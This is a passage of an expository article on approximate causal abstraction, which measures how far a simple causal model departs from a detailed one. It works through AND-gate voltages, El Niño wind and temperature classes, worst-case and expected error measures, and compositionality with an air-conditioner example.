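# Approximate causal abstraction: measuring how far a simple causal model departs from the system it describes

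## Causal models and exact agreement between two levels

Approximate causal abstraction is the part of the theory of causation concerned with measuring how well a simple causal model stands in for a detailed one. Scientists and engineers usually don't work at the most detailed level available. A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, but a physicist studying the effects of heating it works with temperature, pressure and volume. A chip designer thinks in ones and zeros, although the wires carry voltages. Neural network researchers hope to describe large numbers of activations with an algorithm short enough to read. They all need the simpler description to correctly predict the effects of interventions, such as heating the gas or forcing a wire to 0.

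The simpler model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one when the two, after a fixed translation, agree about every such change. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue that the high-level models of science are in general only approximate abstractions. An abstraction error measures how far a pair of models is from exact agreement, and is zero when they agree exactly.

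### One gate, described twice

An AND gate is an electronic component with two input wires and one output wire. The output is on when both inputs are on, and off otherwise. A common way to make one is to combine a NAND gate, whose output is off only when both inputs are on, with an inverter, which swaps on and off. An internal wire connects the two parts.

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and equations. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and a setting of all of these is called a context. Each remaining variable has an equation that determines its value given the others. In the models that Beckers and colleagues consider, no variable depends on itself, either directly or through other variables. The equations can therefore be solved in order, and each context produces exactly one state, meaning a value for every variable that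 has an equation.

In the low-level model of the gate, the context is the pair of voltages that the surrounding circuit applies. Inside the model are four voltages: a and b on the input wires, n on the internal wire and y on the output. The equations for a and b copy the applied voltages. For the other two, take a simplified switching curve f, where f(v) is 5 volts when v is 2 volts or less, 0 volts when v is 3 volts or more, and 5 × (3 − v) in between. Then

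n = f(the lower of a and b)
y = f(n)

Real transistors have smoother curves of roughly this shape. The high-level model has four bits, A, B, N and Y. Its context is a pair of bits, which A and B copy, and its other equations are N = NOT (A AND B) and Y = NOT N.

An intervention sets some of the inside variables to chosen values, removing the equations for those variables and keeping the rest. For example, an engineer might clamp the internal wire at 0.2 volts, written n ← 0.2. The surrounding circuit still determines the inputs, and n still determines the output y, so y goes to 5 volts whatever the inputs are. Observing the gate without intervening would never reveal this, because a high output then always comes with two high inputs.

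A causal model also includes a list of allowed interventions. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. Somebody who cannot reach the switch and has no curtains can remove one bulb, the other, both or neither, so the list has four entries. A list can also exclude interventions that may not make sense. For example, Beckers and colleagues ask what it would mean, under the ideal gas law, to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant.

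### From voltages to bits

The abstraction map, written τ, turns each low-level state into a high-level state. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses voltage bands for a simulated transistor circuit, one of whose outputs is the AND of its inputs, and τ can use the same bands for the gate. A voltage between −0.5 and 0.5 volts counts as 0, one between 4.5 and 5.5 volts counts as 1, and any other voltage has no translation.

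Engineers deliberately leave a gap between the bands. *From Physical Devices to RTL Models* (Ecker, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers hold a gate's output to a stricter standard than the next gate's input. A gate that sends a 0 outputs a voltage below some limit, and the receiving gate still reads a somewhat higher voltage as 0. This difference, called the noise margin, is how much a signal can degrade between gates without changing the bit. Each gate then restores the signal it receives. In the model above, inputs of 4.8 and 4.7 volts produce an output of exactly 5 volts.

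The abstraction map also determines which high-level intervention, if any, corresponds to a given low-level one. For example, a ← 4.9 corresponds to A ← 1, because translating all the voltage combinations in which a is 4.9 and the other wires have a translation gives exactly the bit combinations in which A is 1. Matching interventions in this way defines the induced map on interventions, ω. Clamping a at 2.5 volts has no high-level counterpart, because no state with that voltage has a translation.

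Rubenstein and colleagues gave the first definition of exact agreement between causal models, but they did not derive the pairing of interventions from τ. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed that the earlier definition allowed two clearly different models to each count as an exact transformation of the other, and they derived the pairing from τ instead. In one of their examples, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level model records only each group's total. Forcing a single voter to vote yes leaves the group's total anywhere from 1 to 33. No high-level intervention corresponds to this, so it must be excluded from the allowed interventions.

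A last map, τ_U, takes low-level contexts to high-level ones, as τ does for states. For example, it maps applied voltages of 4.8 and 0.3 to the context (1, 0).

### Two routes to the same state

Picture a square. At the bottom left is a low-level context together with a low-level intervention, and at the bottom right are the voltages that result. At the top left is the same context and intervention in bits, and at the top right a high-level state. Two routes lead from the bottom left corner to the top right. One runs along the bottom and then up: work out the voltages, intervention included, and read them as bits. The other runs up and then along the top: translate the context and the intervention, and solve the Boolean equations. The high-level model is an exact abstraction when both routes end in the same state, for every context u and every allowed intervention x:

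τ(M_L(u, x)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(x))

Here M_L(u, x) is the state of the low-level model in context u under intervention x, and M_H is defined the same way for the high-level model. Beckers and colleagues also require τ to reach every high-level state and τ_U to reach every high-level context, so that each one corresponds to at least one low-level state or context.

The table follows both routes for two inputs, and then for the first input again with the internal wire clamped.

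| Applied voltages | Intervention in volts | Resulting a, b, n, y | Read as bits | Intervention in bits | Boolean A, B, N, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8, 0.3 | none | 4.8, 0.3, 5, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | none | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 4.8, 4.7 | none | 4.8, 4.7, 0, 5 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | none | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 4.8, 0.3 | n ← 0.2 | 4.8, 0.3, 0.2, 5 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | N ← 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

Four high-level contexts and 81 high-level interventions (an experimenter can leave each of the four bits alone, force it to 0 or force it to 1) make 324 combinations, each with many versions in volts. The two levels agree in all of them, provided that the surrounding circuit and the experimenter apply only voltages inside the two bands. If a and b both lie in the upper band, the lower of them is above 4.5 volts and n is 0. If either lies in the lower band, the lower of them is under 0.5 volts and n is 5. Both results fall in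 the band that NOT (A AND B) requires, and the same check works for the inverter. Because each equation agrees with its Boolean counterpart separately, the two levels agree whichever wires the experimenter clamps.

### Maps that work group by group

The gate's abstraction map computes each bit from the voltage on its own wire, so the bit A depends only on the voltage a. Beckers and Halpern call such a map constructive. In general, a constructive map sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and computes each high-level variable from its own group alone. A further group, which may be empty, holds the unmapped variables, which the high-level model ignores. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, separates the decision about which variables belong together from the decision about how their values translate.

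A group can contain more than one wire. Méloux and colleagues also simulate an adder for two-bit numbers, where a pair of wires becomes a single variable with values from 0 to 3. Beckers and Halpern give an example of a map that is not constructive. It computes an object's kinetic and potential energy from its speed, height and mass. Both energies depend on the mass, so the groups of variables that determine them overlap.

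Variables can safely be combined into one only if they have the same effects. Rubenstein and colleagues recall that medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and got contradictory results from experiments with different diets. Total cholesterol is the sum of two substances, one that raises the risk of heart disease and one that lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect that a high-level model could represent.

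Ignoring a variable carries a similar risk. Dropping N from the Boolean model leaves a three-bit model, Y = A AND B, in which the internal wire is unmapped. Clamping that wire at 5 volts now translates into no intervention, because every combination of A, B and Y remains possible. But when both inputs are 1, the clamp forces the real output to 0, while the model still gives 1. The three-bit model is therefore exact only if no allowed intervention acts on the internal wire.

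### How a real gate breaks the equality

If the surrounding circuit applies 4.8 and 2.5 volts, n and y are both 2.5, and the left side of the equality is undefined. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, allow abstraction maps that are undefined for some states and count an untranslatable state as a disagreement. They also mention mapping all such states to one extra value. Hardware simulators already have such a value. Ecker and colleagues describe a symbol X that stands for an unknown or invalid level and keeps the simulator from silently turning an uncertain level into a definite bit.

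However, an X does not make the gate exact. With one input held at 4.8 volts, a second input of 2.2 volts puts the internal wire at 4 volts and the output at 0 volts. A second input of 2.8 volts puts the internal wire at 1 volt and the output at 5 volts, and one of 2.5 volts puts the output in the gap. The second input and the internal wire read X in all three cases, but the output reads 0, 1 and X respectively, so no single rule for Y can match all three.

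A random flip breaks the equality differently. Suppose a stray particle occasionally pushes the output into the opposite band. The particle comes from outside the model, so the context includes it as a switch that is nearly always off. When the switch is on, inputs of 1 and 1 give an output of 0, but the Boolean equations give 1. The definition requires equality in every context, so a single exception violates it, however rare. Adding the same switch to the high-level model would restore the equality, but the model would no longer be a plain AND gate. For models with probabilities, Beckers and colleagues compare the distribution of outcomes under each intervention, and a Boolean gate that never flips fails that test too.

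Méloux and colleagues deliberately degraded their transistor circuit by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 volts to every node. If the readings on a wire that should carry a 1 are normally distributed around 5 volts, only about a quarter of them fall inside the band for 1. Almost all the others fall outside both bands rather than in the band for 0.

A burnt-out transistor damages the gate permanently. If we treat each transistor as a switch, the inverter has one switch that connects the output to the 5-volt supply and another that connects it to ground. If the first never closes again, the output can no longer rise, and (assuming that any leftover charge drains away) the equation for y becomes y = 0. The gate is now always wrong for one of its four input combinations. Yet the broken gate still has an exact abstraction, the Boolean model with the equation Y = 0, because exactness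 is a relation between two models under a map, not a property of the device alone. The size of the error caused by the burnt-out transistor, and whether the device still computes AND, depend on further choices.

### What an error measure has to settle

The equality either holds or fails. To turn it into a numerical measure, Geiger and colleagues require a way to compare two high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, to summarize the comparisons. The gate example shows how much the measure depends on each of these choices.

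The choice of interventions matters most for faults that appear only in special conditions. Testing all four input combinations reveals the dead transistor, but a test that always keeps one input at 0 misses it. The experimenter also has to decide how to carry out A ← 1, which could mean applying 4.6 volts or 5, and whether to disturb the unmapped variables. Méloux and colleagues disturb them because, they argue, calling a component irrelevant is a strong claim that needs testing like any other.

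Outcomes can be compared by checking whether all the bits match, counting the bits that differ, or giving some bits more weight. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice open, because two researchers with the same data may care about different variables. When a voltage falls in the gap, someone must also decide whether X is as far from 1 as 0 is.

The disagreements then have to be combined into a single score. A gate whose output flips once in a million runs scores as badly as one with a dead transistor if we use the largest disagreement, but looks nearly perfect if we average over runs.

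Finally, a measure can check the output alone or the internal variables too. For example, a Boolean model with N = A AND B and Y = N gives the right output for every input, but its internal bit N is always wrong if a high voltage on the gate's internal wire is read as 1. Checking only the output on ordinary inputs would miss this error, while checking the internal wire would detect it every time. Méloux and colleagues built a case of this kind for their adder by inverting the internal carry bits and compensating further on. If a high voltage on the gate's internal wire is read as 0 instead, the Boolean model is an exact abstraction of the gate.

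## Pacific winds and sea temperatures: worst-case and expected error

Engineers design a logic gate so that its voltages fall into two narrow bands, but a simple model of the weather has to group together states whose effects differ. Beckers and colleagues develop their error measures using El Niño as an example. Winds from the east normally push the surface water of the equatorial Pacific westwards, and cold water rises off South America to replace it. During El Niño, which happens every three to seven years, this circulation weakens and the eastern Pacific becomes unusually warm. La Niña is the opposite phase, with more cold water rising than usual.

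### Wind and temperature states learned from data

By convention, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration defines El Niño as water in a certain rectangle of the Pacific averaging more than 0.5°C warmer than normal over three months. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) asked whether an algorithm would find El Niño without access to this definition. They used 13,140 maps of the east–west wind and as many of sea surface temperature, covering 1979 to 2014. Each map is a weekly average on a grid of 9 by 55 points.

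In Chalupka and colleagues' theory, two wind maps belong to the same class if setting the wind to one or the other would give every temperature map the same probability. Two temperature maps belong to the same class if they are equally probable under every setting of the wind. The classes are the values of two high-level variables. Real maps never meet these conditions exactly, so the algorithm groups maps that come close. A neural network learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map, and the algorithm grouped wind maps that led to similar predictions. It then grouped temperature maps by how closely they resembled the maps recorded under each class of wind. The researchers asked for four classes of each kind and named the classes once they had seen the results. The table gives, for each wind class, the share of weeks that fell into each temperature class.

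| Wind class | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The name "El Niño" fits the second temperature class because the official rectangle was more than 0.5°C warmer than usual in about three quarters of that class's weeks. The class appeared only when the wind at the equator was unusually westerly. As a check, Chalupka and colleagues shuffled the weeks to pair each wind map with a random temperature map. The wind classes then made almost no difference to the temperature. Ordinary clustering, which groups maps by their appearance, never identified El Niño more precisely than their method did, even with 16 clusters.

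A causal reading of the table is less secure because the data come from observation, not experiment. Sea temperature also affects the wind by changing the air pressure, and the study compared wind and temperature in the same week. There is also a problem in principle, since probabilities picked at random would almost never produce groups of maps with exactly equal effects. Chalupka and colleagues conclude that a science that uses such high-level variables has to assume that this condition holds at least approximately.

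Beckers and colleagues ask how to measure the degree of approximation. They leave out feedback and delay. In their low-level model, the wind map is a cause of the temperature map, and the context contains other influences. In the high-level model, a wind class C is a cause of a temperature class E. Nobody can set the wind over the Pacific, but the intervention is well defined as a hypothetical, and many different wind maps correspond to the same intervention on C.

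### The largest disagreement

A miniature version of the climate model is enough to work through the definitions. It has four wind patterns, and each leads to a temperature score. The high-level model sorts the patterns into two classes, weak and strong, and predicts one score for each class.

| Wind pattern | Score in the low-level model | Class | Score in the high-level model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
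| 1 | 0 | weak | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | weak | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | strong | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | strong | 5 | 2 |

Beckers and colleagues start with the easier case of two models that have the same variables and differ only in their equations. They call such models similar. Suppose a second researcher also distinguishes all four patterns, but believes that they lead to scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5. To compare the two models we need a distance d between states, which here is the difference between the scores. Then we take the largest distance over all contexts u and allowed interventions x:

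d_max(M₁, M₂) = max over u and x of d(M₁(u, x), M₂(u, x))

For these two models, d_max is 2 because of the fourth pattern. One model is an α-approximation of another if d_max is at most α, which means no prediction is off by more than α.

Researchers more commonly compare causal models by their graphs, for example by counting the arrows present in one and missing from the other. That count doesn't reflect what the models predict about interventions. A refinement counts the pairs of variables for which intervening on one affects the other differently in the two models. Beckers and colleagues object that this covers interventions on only one variable at a time, so it misses some differences that appear only when an experimenter changes several together. They also object that it doesn't measure how much two predictions differ. Neither count applies to models with different variables, which is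 the case that matters for abstraction.

For a low-level and a high-level model, the distance compares the two routes around the square described earlier:

d_τ(M_L, M_H) = min over τ_U of max over u and x of d(τ(M_L(u, x)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(x)))

The maximum covers every low-level context and every allowed low-level intervention, so it includes every way of carrying out a given high-level intervention, however unusual. In the miniature model, both routes give the same wind class, so only the scores can differ, and the worst-case error is 2.

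The minimum is over the maps from low-level to high-level contexts. Beckers and colleagues think that this map plays no major role, so they use whichever one makes the models agree best. Without the minimum, a good model could get a large error merely because its contexts were labelled in the wrong order. But the minimum is taken outside the maximum, so the same map must be used for all contexts and interventions.

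The definition agrees with the earlier ones in two special cases. The distance is zero if and only if the high-level model is an exact abstraction. If the two models are similar and τ leaves every state unchanged, d_τ is at most α exactly when d_max is at most α.

A worst-case measure also affects which high-level model looks best. Predicting 0.5 for weak winds and 6 for strong winds would halve the worst-case error to 1. No other pair of predictions can do better, because the model has to give the same answer for the scores 5 and 7, which are 2 apart.

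### Averaging over contexts

Suppose the miniature model also has a rare disturbance. In one week out of twenty, a mass of warm water arrives from elsewhere and adds 10 to the score, but the high-level model does not include this effect. This raises the worst-case error from 2 to 12, however rare the disturbance is, because the fourth pattern can now lead to a score of 17 when the high-level model predicts 5.

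If the contexts have probabilities, we can replace the maximum over contexts by an average and keep the maximum over interventions:

min over τ_U of max over x of Σ_u Pr(u) × d(τ(M_L(u, x)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(x)))

For the fourth pattern the average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 12 = 2.5. The other patterns have averages of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so the expected error is the largest of these, 2.5. We now minimize only over maps that turn the low-level probabilities into the high-level ones, so we can't make the error look smaller by matching a rare context with a common one.

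An average error of 2.5 could come from a constant small error or a rare large one. For users who care only about large errors, Beckers and colleagues define a distance d_β, the probability that the models differ by at least β under the worst intervention. With β = 5, the miniature model has an error of 0.05, since only the disturbance causes a difference that large. With β = 2, the error is 1, because the fourth pattern is off by at least 2 in every context.

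Beckers and colleagues state that the expected error is also zero exactly when the high-level model is an exact abstraction. Zero expected error does imply exactness, but an exact abstraction can have a nonzero expected error, because exactness for models with probabilities requires only that the distributions of outcomes match under each intervention, not that the models agree in each context. Suppose a lamp depends on a switch and a hidden fair coin. In the low-level model, the lamp lights on heads if the switch is down and on tails if the switch is up. In the high-level model, it lights on heads whatever the switch does. In both models, the lamp is lit half of the time for either switch position, so the abstraction is exact by the definition. But if we match heads with heads, the models disagree on every toss when the switch is up, and if we match heads with tails, they disagree on every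 toss when it is down. The expected error is therefore as large as it can be.

Later authors often avoid this by comparing the two distributions directly. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023), for instance, defines the abstraction error as the discrepancy between the two models' distributions, averaged over interventions.

### How somebody carries out the intervention

All the distances so far are based on the worst possible choice of low-level intervention, which is often too strict. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. In principle, one could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. But people who talk about setting the temperature don't mean that, and if the heater has a fan, the air will most likely be roughly the same temperature throughout the room.

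An intervention distribution expresses this kind of knowledge. For each high-level intervention y, it gives the probability Pr(x | y) that somebody carries it out by means of the low-level intervention x. Every x that translates into y must have a positive probability, and no other x may have one. The error is then

min over τ_U of max over y of Σ_u Pr(u) Σ_x Pr(x | y) × d(τ(M_L(u, x)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(x)))

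The maximum is now over high-level interventions only. In the miniature model without the disturbance, suppose both patterns in each class are equally likely. Setting the wind to "weak" gives an average error of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and setting it to "strong" gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The model's error is the larger value, 1. If "strong" instead comes from the third pattern nine times in ten, its average error is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the model's error is then 0.5, the average for "weak".

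The same model thus has an error of 2, 1 or 0.5. The ranking of models can change too. The predictions 0.5 and 6, which minimize the worst-case error, have an error of 1 under the last distribution, twice that of the original predictions. Anyone who reports a low expected error is also making a claim about how people will intervene. If a new way of producing strong winds nearly always gave the fourth pattern, the original model's expected error would rise to almost 2, although neither model had changed.

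Eberhardt later pursued this idea in a setting where a lot of applied research depends on it. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, studies treatments that are sums of several components, such as years of education. Economists who cannot run an experiment on education look for an instrument, meaning something that shifts people's education and affects their wages in no other way. One well-known study used people's quarter of birth. But a year of education can consist of very different things. Suppose that a year of one kind of schooling raises wages by 2 percent and a year of another kind by 8 percent. A policy that adds half a year of each raises wages by 5 percent. An instrument that shifts only the first kind gives an estimate of 2 percent, which does not predict the policy's effect.

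Tsao and colleagues argue that any causal claim about an aggregate implicitly assumes a distribution over the ways of realizing it. They identify two conditions under which the usual estimate is correct. Either the components' effects are proportional to their weights in the total (in the example, both kinds of schooling would have to be equally valuable), or the policy shifts the components in a way that is tuned to the instrument. They consider both conditions contrived.

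*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that even the direction of causation between two averages can depend on the available actions. For example, suppose that X₁ affects Y₁, and that Y₂ affects X₂. Somebody who can change only X₁ will find that the average of the Xs affects the average of the Ys, while somebody who can change only Y₂ will find the reverse.

The one maximum left in the formula is over high-level interventions, which accounts for a user who might choose any of them. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* averages over interventions as well, with equal weights unless the modeller has reason to give some more weight. In the last version of the miniature model, equal weights for "weak" and "strong" would give (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. Interchange accuracy, a common measure in research on neural networks, is also an average. Geiger and colleagues show that it is a special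 case of approximate abstraction in which each comparison scores 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't.

### Splitting an approximate abstraction into two steps

Physicists can explain the ideal gas law in two steps. First they assume that molecules collide elastically and without friction, which is an approximation at the same level of detail. Then they replace the molecules' kinetic energy with temperature, which is an abstraction. Beckers and colleagues ask how the error behaves when we combine such steps, and whether we can always split an approximate abstraction into them.

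Exact abstraction and approximation are simple to combine if the exact abstraction comes first. If M_H is an exact abstraction of the low-level model and another high-level model is within α of M_H, then the other model is an approximate abstraction of the low-level model with an error of at most α. This is because M_H always gives exactly the translated low-level state, so the other model's distance from M_H is also its distance from that state.

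If the approximation comes first, its error is a distance between low-level states, and τ can magnify it. Suppose a high-level variable records only whether the sea is more than 0.5°C warmer than normal, and a wrong answer counts as a distance of 1. If a simplified low-level model gives 0.51°C when the true value is 0.49°C, it is off by 0.02°C, but the high-level state is wrong. The ratio of the distance after applying τ to the distance before is 1/0.02 = 50. The factor k is the largest such ratio over all contexts and interventions, so an approximation with an error of α, followed by an exact abstraction, has an error of at most k × α.

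Computing k from this definition requires running both low-level models and translating all the results, which is already enough to calculate the error directly. The result is more useful if the form of τ limits k in advance. For example, if τ averages the temperatures on a map, and we measure the distance between maps by the largest difference at any grid point, then k cannot exceed 1. If τ applies a sharp threshold, k has no such limit unless the temperatures stay away from the threshold, as a gate's voltages do when there is a gap between the voltage bands. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses a similar condition to bound the error of high-level models learned from data. If no equation can magnify a change in its inputs by more than a fixed factor, the error is at most proportional to the quantity that training minimizes.

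Splitting an approximate abstraction into an approximation and an exact abstraction is harder. In the miniature model, the approximation has to come first. Changing the low-level scores from 0, 1, 5, 7 to 1, 1, 5, 5 gives the second researcher's model, which is within 2 of the original low-level model, and the high-level model is an exact abstraction of this changed model. Starting with an exact abstraction of the original low-level model is impossible with the same two classes, because patterns 1 and 2 both carry out the intervention "weak" but lead to scores of 0 and 1.

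Beckers and colleagues give two examples in which no exact high-level model exists because it would need circular causation, which they do not allow. In one, the low-level model is a chain in which X₁ copies the context, X₂ copies X₁, and X₃ copies X₂. The high-level model groups the two ends of the chain into one variable, Y₁ = (X₁, X₃), and keeps the middle as Y₂. Experimenters may set either the middle or both ends together. When they set both ends, the middle follows X₁, so Y₂ depends on Y₁. When they set the middle, X₃ follows it, so Y₁ depends on Y₂. An exact high-level model would need both dependences.

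The low-level model in this example is easy to repair. If X₃ copies the context instead of copying X₂, setting the middle variable, X₂, no longer affects either end, and the high-level model with Y₁ = (context, context) and Y₂ = the first part of Y₁ becomes exact.

Their other example can't be repaired even at the low level. Three bits A, B and C all copy a context that is always 0. The high-level model has two variables, one for whether A and B differ and one for whether B and C differ, and the model always predicts "no" for both. Setting only A or only B translates into no high-level intervention, since both high-level variables could still take any value. Yet setting B to 1 while the others stay at 0 makes both answers "yes". For the prediction to hold, A would have to follow B whenever an experimenter sets B, and B would have to follow A whenever an experimenter sets A, so the dependence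 would again be circular.

In this last example, both high-level variables are computed from the bit B, so the map is not constructive. A constructive map computes each high-level variable from a separate group of low-level variables. For these maps, Beckers and colleagues prove that a low-level repair always exists and that one can find it in time polynomial in the number of interventions times the number of contexts. For other maps, they show only that one can check a proposed repair in polynomial time.

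The theorem shows that an approximate abstraction with a constructive map splits into an approximation and an exact abstraction, but the approximation may be very poor. The proof builds the repaired low-level model by taking each high-level prediction and picking some low-level state that translates into it, regardless of what the original model did. If the high-level model records only whether the sea is more than 0.5°C too warm, the repaired model may replace a week that is 0.6°C too warm with one that is 3°C too warm. The two low-level models are "similar" in the technical sense that only their equations differ, but the theorem sets no limit on the distance between them.

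### Choosing the distance

Every number in this section depends on the distance d between high-level states. Beckers and colleagues, who leave it to the user, give an example with gender and height among the variables. A researcher who has no interest in gender can give it a weight of zero, so that wrong predictions about it cost nothing, and another researcher can do the same with height. They accept that this choice makes a crucial difference to how good an abstraction seems. (Strictly speaking, a weight of zero breaks their own requirement that only identical states have a distance of zero. With such a weight, a zero error shows exactness only for the variables that still count.)

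The miniature model supports the view that a single number may not describe a high-level model's quality for every user. A fishing fleet that stays in port whenever the score is above 4 needs to know only which side of 4 the score is on, and the high-level model gets this right for all four patterns. But for an insurer whose payments rise with the score, the model's error on the fourth pattern leads to a real loss.

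Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, grant that an adjustable distance can focus on what is of interest, but they see two problems. First, to set a distance on the high-level states, somebody must already have chosen the high-level variables and must decide how much each one matters. That is awkward if the error measure is meant to help find good high-level variables. Second, if we know the task, we don't need a distance between models, because we can check how well actions based on the simple model work. The fleet, for example, can count the days on which it would wrongly stay in port. If we don't know the task, we have no basis for choosing the distance, and should prefer a measure of general resemblance that will pick out models useful for many tasks.

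Their own measure uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares probability distributions by how well one can tell from a sample which distribution it came from. It does not need a distance between outcomes. But if both models predict a definite score, any two different scores count as completely different, so predicting 5 when the answer is 7 is as bad as predicting 5 when the answer is 0. The modeller also still has to choose how finely the high-level variable divides the scale, which determines whether 5.1 and 5.2 are different outcomes.

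The dilemma seems too sharp, because most users know something about their task, but not everything. A climate agency cannot list all the decisions that its forecasts will influence, but it does know that an error of 2°C will usually do more harm than an error of 0.1°C, and a distance is a natural way to express this. The point about the order of events is stronger. When an algorithm compares thousands of candidate abstractions with different variables, nobody can set the weights for each by hand, and errors measured on different scales are not comparable. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) leaves the distance as one of several choices in a general template for error measures, because a single measure of consistency may not reflect an agent's priorities.

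### When the probabilities of contexts are uncertain

An expected error also depends on the probabilities of the contexts, which people usually have to estimate from data. Chalupka and colleagues had 36 years of Pacific weather data, and the next 36 years may be different. A worst case over all possible contexts doesn't require these probabilities, but it gives rare disturbances as much weight as common ones. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) consider all the distributions of contexts within a certain radius of the estimated one, and look for the abstraction map whose average error is smallest under the worst of these distributions. They measure the radius by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A radius of zero means relying entirely on the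 estimate, and as the radius grows without limit, the requirement approaches agreement under every possible distribution.

A theorem helps the analyst choose the radius. With enough data, the true distribution lies within that radius with a high probability that the analyst can set. The required radius shrinks slowly, roughly as N^(−1/d) for N samples and d variables (if d is more than 2). For a low-level model with six variables, halving the radius takes about 64 times as much data.

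Felekis and colleagues also bound the error that can occur inside the radius. They restrict the abstraction map to linear ones, which a matrix T represents. Let r_L and r_H be the total amounts by which the samples at the two levels may shift, and let z be the misfit between the levels on the original data for a given intervention. The worst-case error, which they measure in squares, is then at most the average over interventions of

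(r_H + z + r_L × ‖T‖)²

where ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a change in the low-level state. It does the same job as the factor k above. For example, if z is 3 for every intervention, both shifts are at most 1 and T can double a change, the error may rise from 9 to at most (1 + 3 + 2)² = 36.

In their experiments they added noise to the test data and compared their method with the same kind of search at a radius of zero. On linear simulated systems with little noise, the radius-zero version was slightly better, because protecting against noise loses some accuracy when there is little of it. When every sample was corrupted, the results varied by dataset. On images of coloured digits, the robust method with the radius from the theorem had an error of 215, against 22,201 at radius zero and 471 for the best of the other methods. On data from battery manufacturing, its error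 was 297 against 320, with standard deviations of around 150, so the advantage is small compared with the scatter.

They also report that the method copes with other modelling mistakes, but this depends on the radius. In a linear simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, they deliberately matched some low-level interventions with the wrong high-level ones. With the radius from the theorem, the robust method did worse than the search at radius zero, with an error of 459 against 306. It did about as well, with an error of 304, only at a much larger radius, which they had selected because it performed best. The theorem concerns the probabilities of contexts and assumes that the rest of the setup is right, including the causal graphs and the matching of interventions.

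## Two air conditioners in one room: when small errors fail to add up

Modellers often simplify a model in several steps. One specialist simplifies the ocean in a climate model, another simplifies the atmosphere, and a third later merges some of the remaining variables. Each compares the new model with the previous one, because checking against the most detailed model every time is slow and sometimes impossible. This is safe if every step is exact, because two exact transformations in a row make an exact transformation. Rubenstein and colleagues proved this, and Beckers and Halpern proved the same for their stricter definition.

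Rischel and Weichwald argue that an error measure should be compositional, meaning that the error of two successive simplifications is at most the sum of their separate errors. One of the most common ways of comparing probability distributions lacks this property.

### Removing one influence at a time

Their example is a room with two air conditioners. Each has a setting from 1 to 100, and the temperature is also on a scale from 1 to 100. On an ordinary day all settings are equally likely, and the two air conditioners are independent. In the reference model M, the probability of temperature n is proportional to

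- 1/n² if both air conditioners are at 100,
- 1/n³ if only the first is at 100,
- 1/100ⁿ if the first is at any other setting, which makes the temperature 1 on 99 percent of such days.

The model M′ removes the influence of the second air conditioner and is otherwise as close to M as possible. On ordinary days when the first is at 100, the second is also at 100 one time in a hundred, so for that setting M′ predicts a mixture of 1 percent of the first distribution and 99 percent of the second. The model M″ removes the influence of the first air conditioner too. It predicts the same distribution of temperatures at every setting, made up of 1 percent of that mixture and 99 percent of the third distribution. All three models have the same three variables, and M′ and M″ only remove causal arrows.

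Now suppose that somebody sets both air conditioners to 100. The formulas give these predictions:

| Temperature | M | M′ | M″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 83.0% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| 3 or more | 23.5% | 6.6% | 0.08% |

M predicts a temperature above 1 in 39 percent of cases, and M″ does so in about 1.2 percent. (The paper prints 0.01 percent for M″, which does not fit its own formulas.) Under ordinary conditions, both settings are at 100 on only one day in 10,000, so everyday data would hardly reveal the difference.

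To put a number on each step, Rischel and Weichwald first use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a reference distribution p and a substitute q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x))

The logarithm measures how much more probable x is under p than under q, and the sum averages this over outcomes drawn from p. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical. It is very large if something that often happens under p is nearly impossible under q. With both settings at 100, the divergence is 0.22 from M to M′ and 0.39 from M′ to M″. The divergence from M to M″ is 1.52, more than twice the sum of the two steps, 0.61.

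### Where the extra error comes from

The logarithms themselves do add up. If p, q and r are the predictions of M, M′ and M″, then ln(p/r) = ln(p/q) + ln(q/r) for every temperature. Averaging both sides over p gives

D(p‖r) = D(p‖q) + Σ p(x) × ln(q(x)/r(x))

The last term is the same as the divergence of the second step, D(q‖r), except that it weights each temperature by its probability under M instead of under M′.

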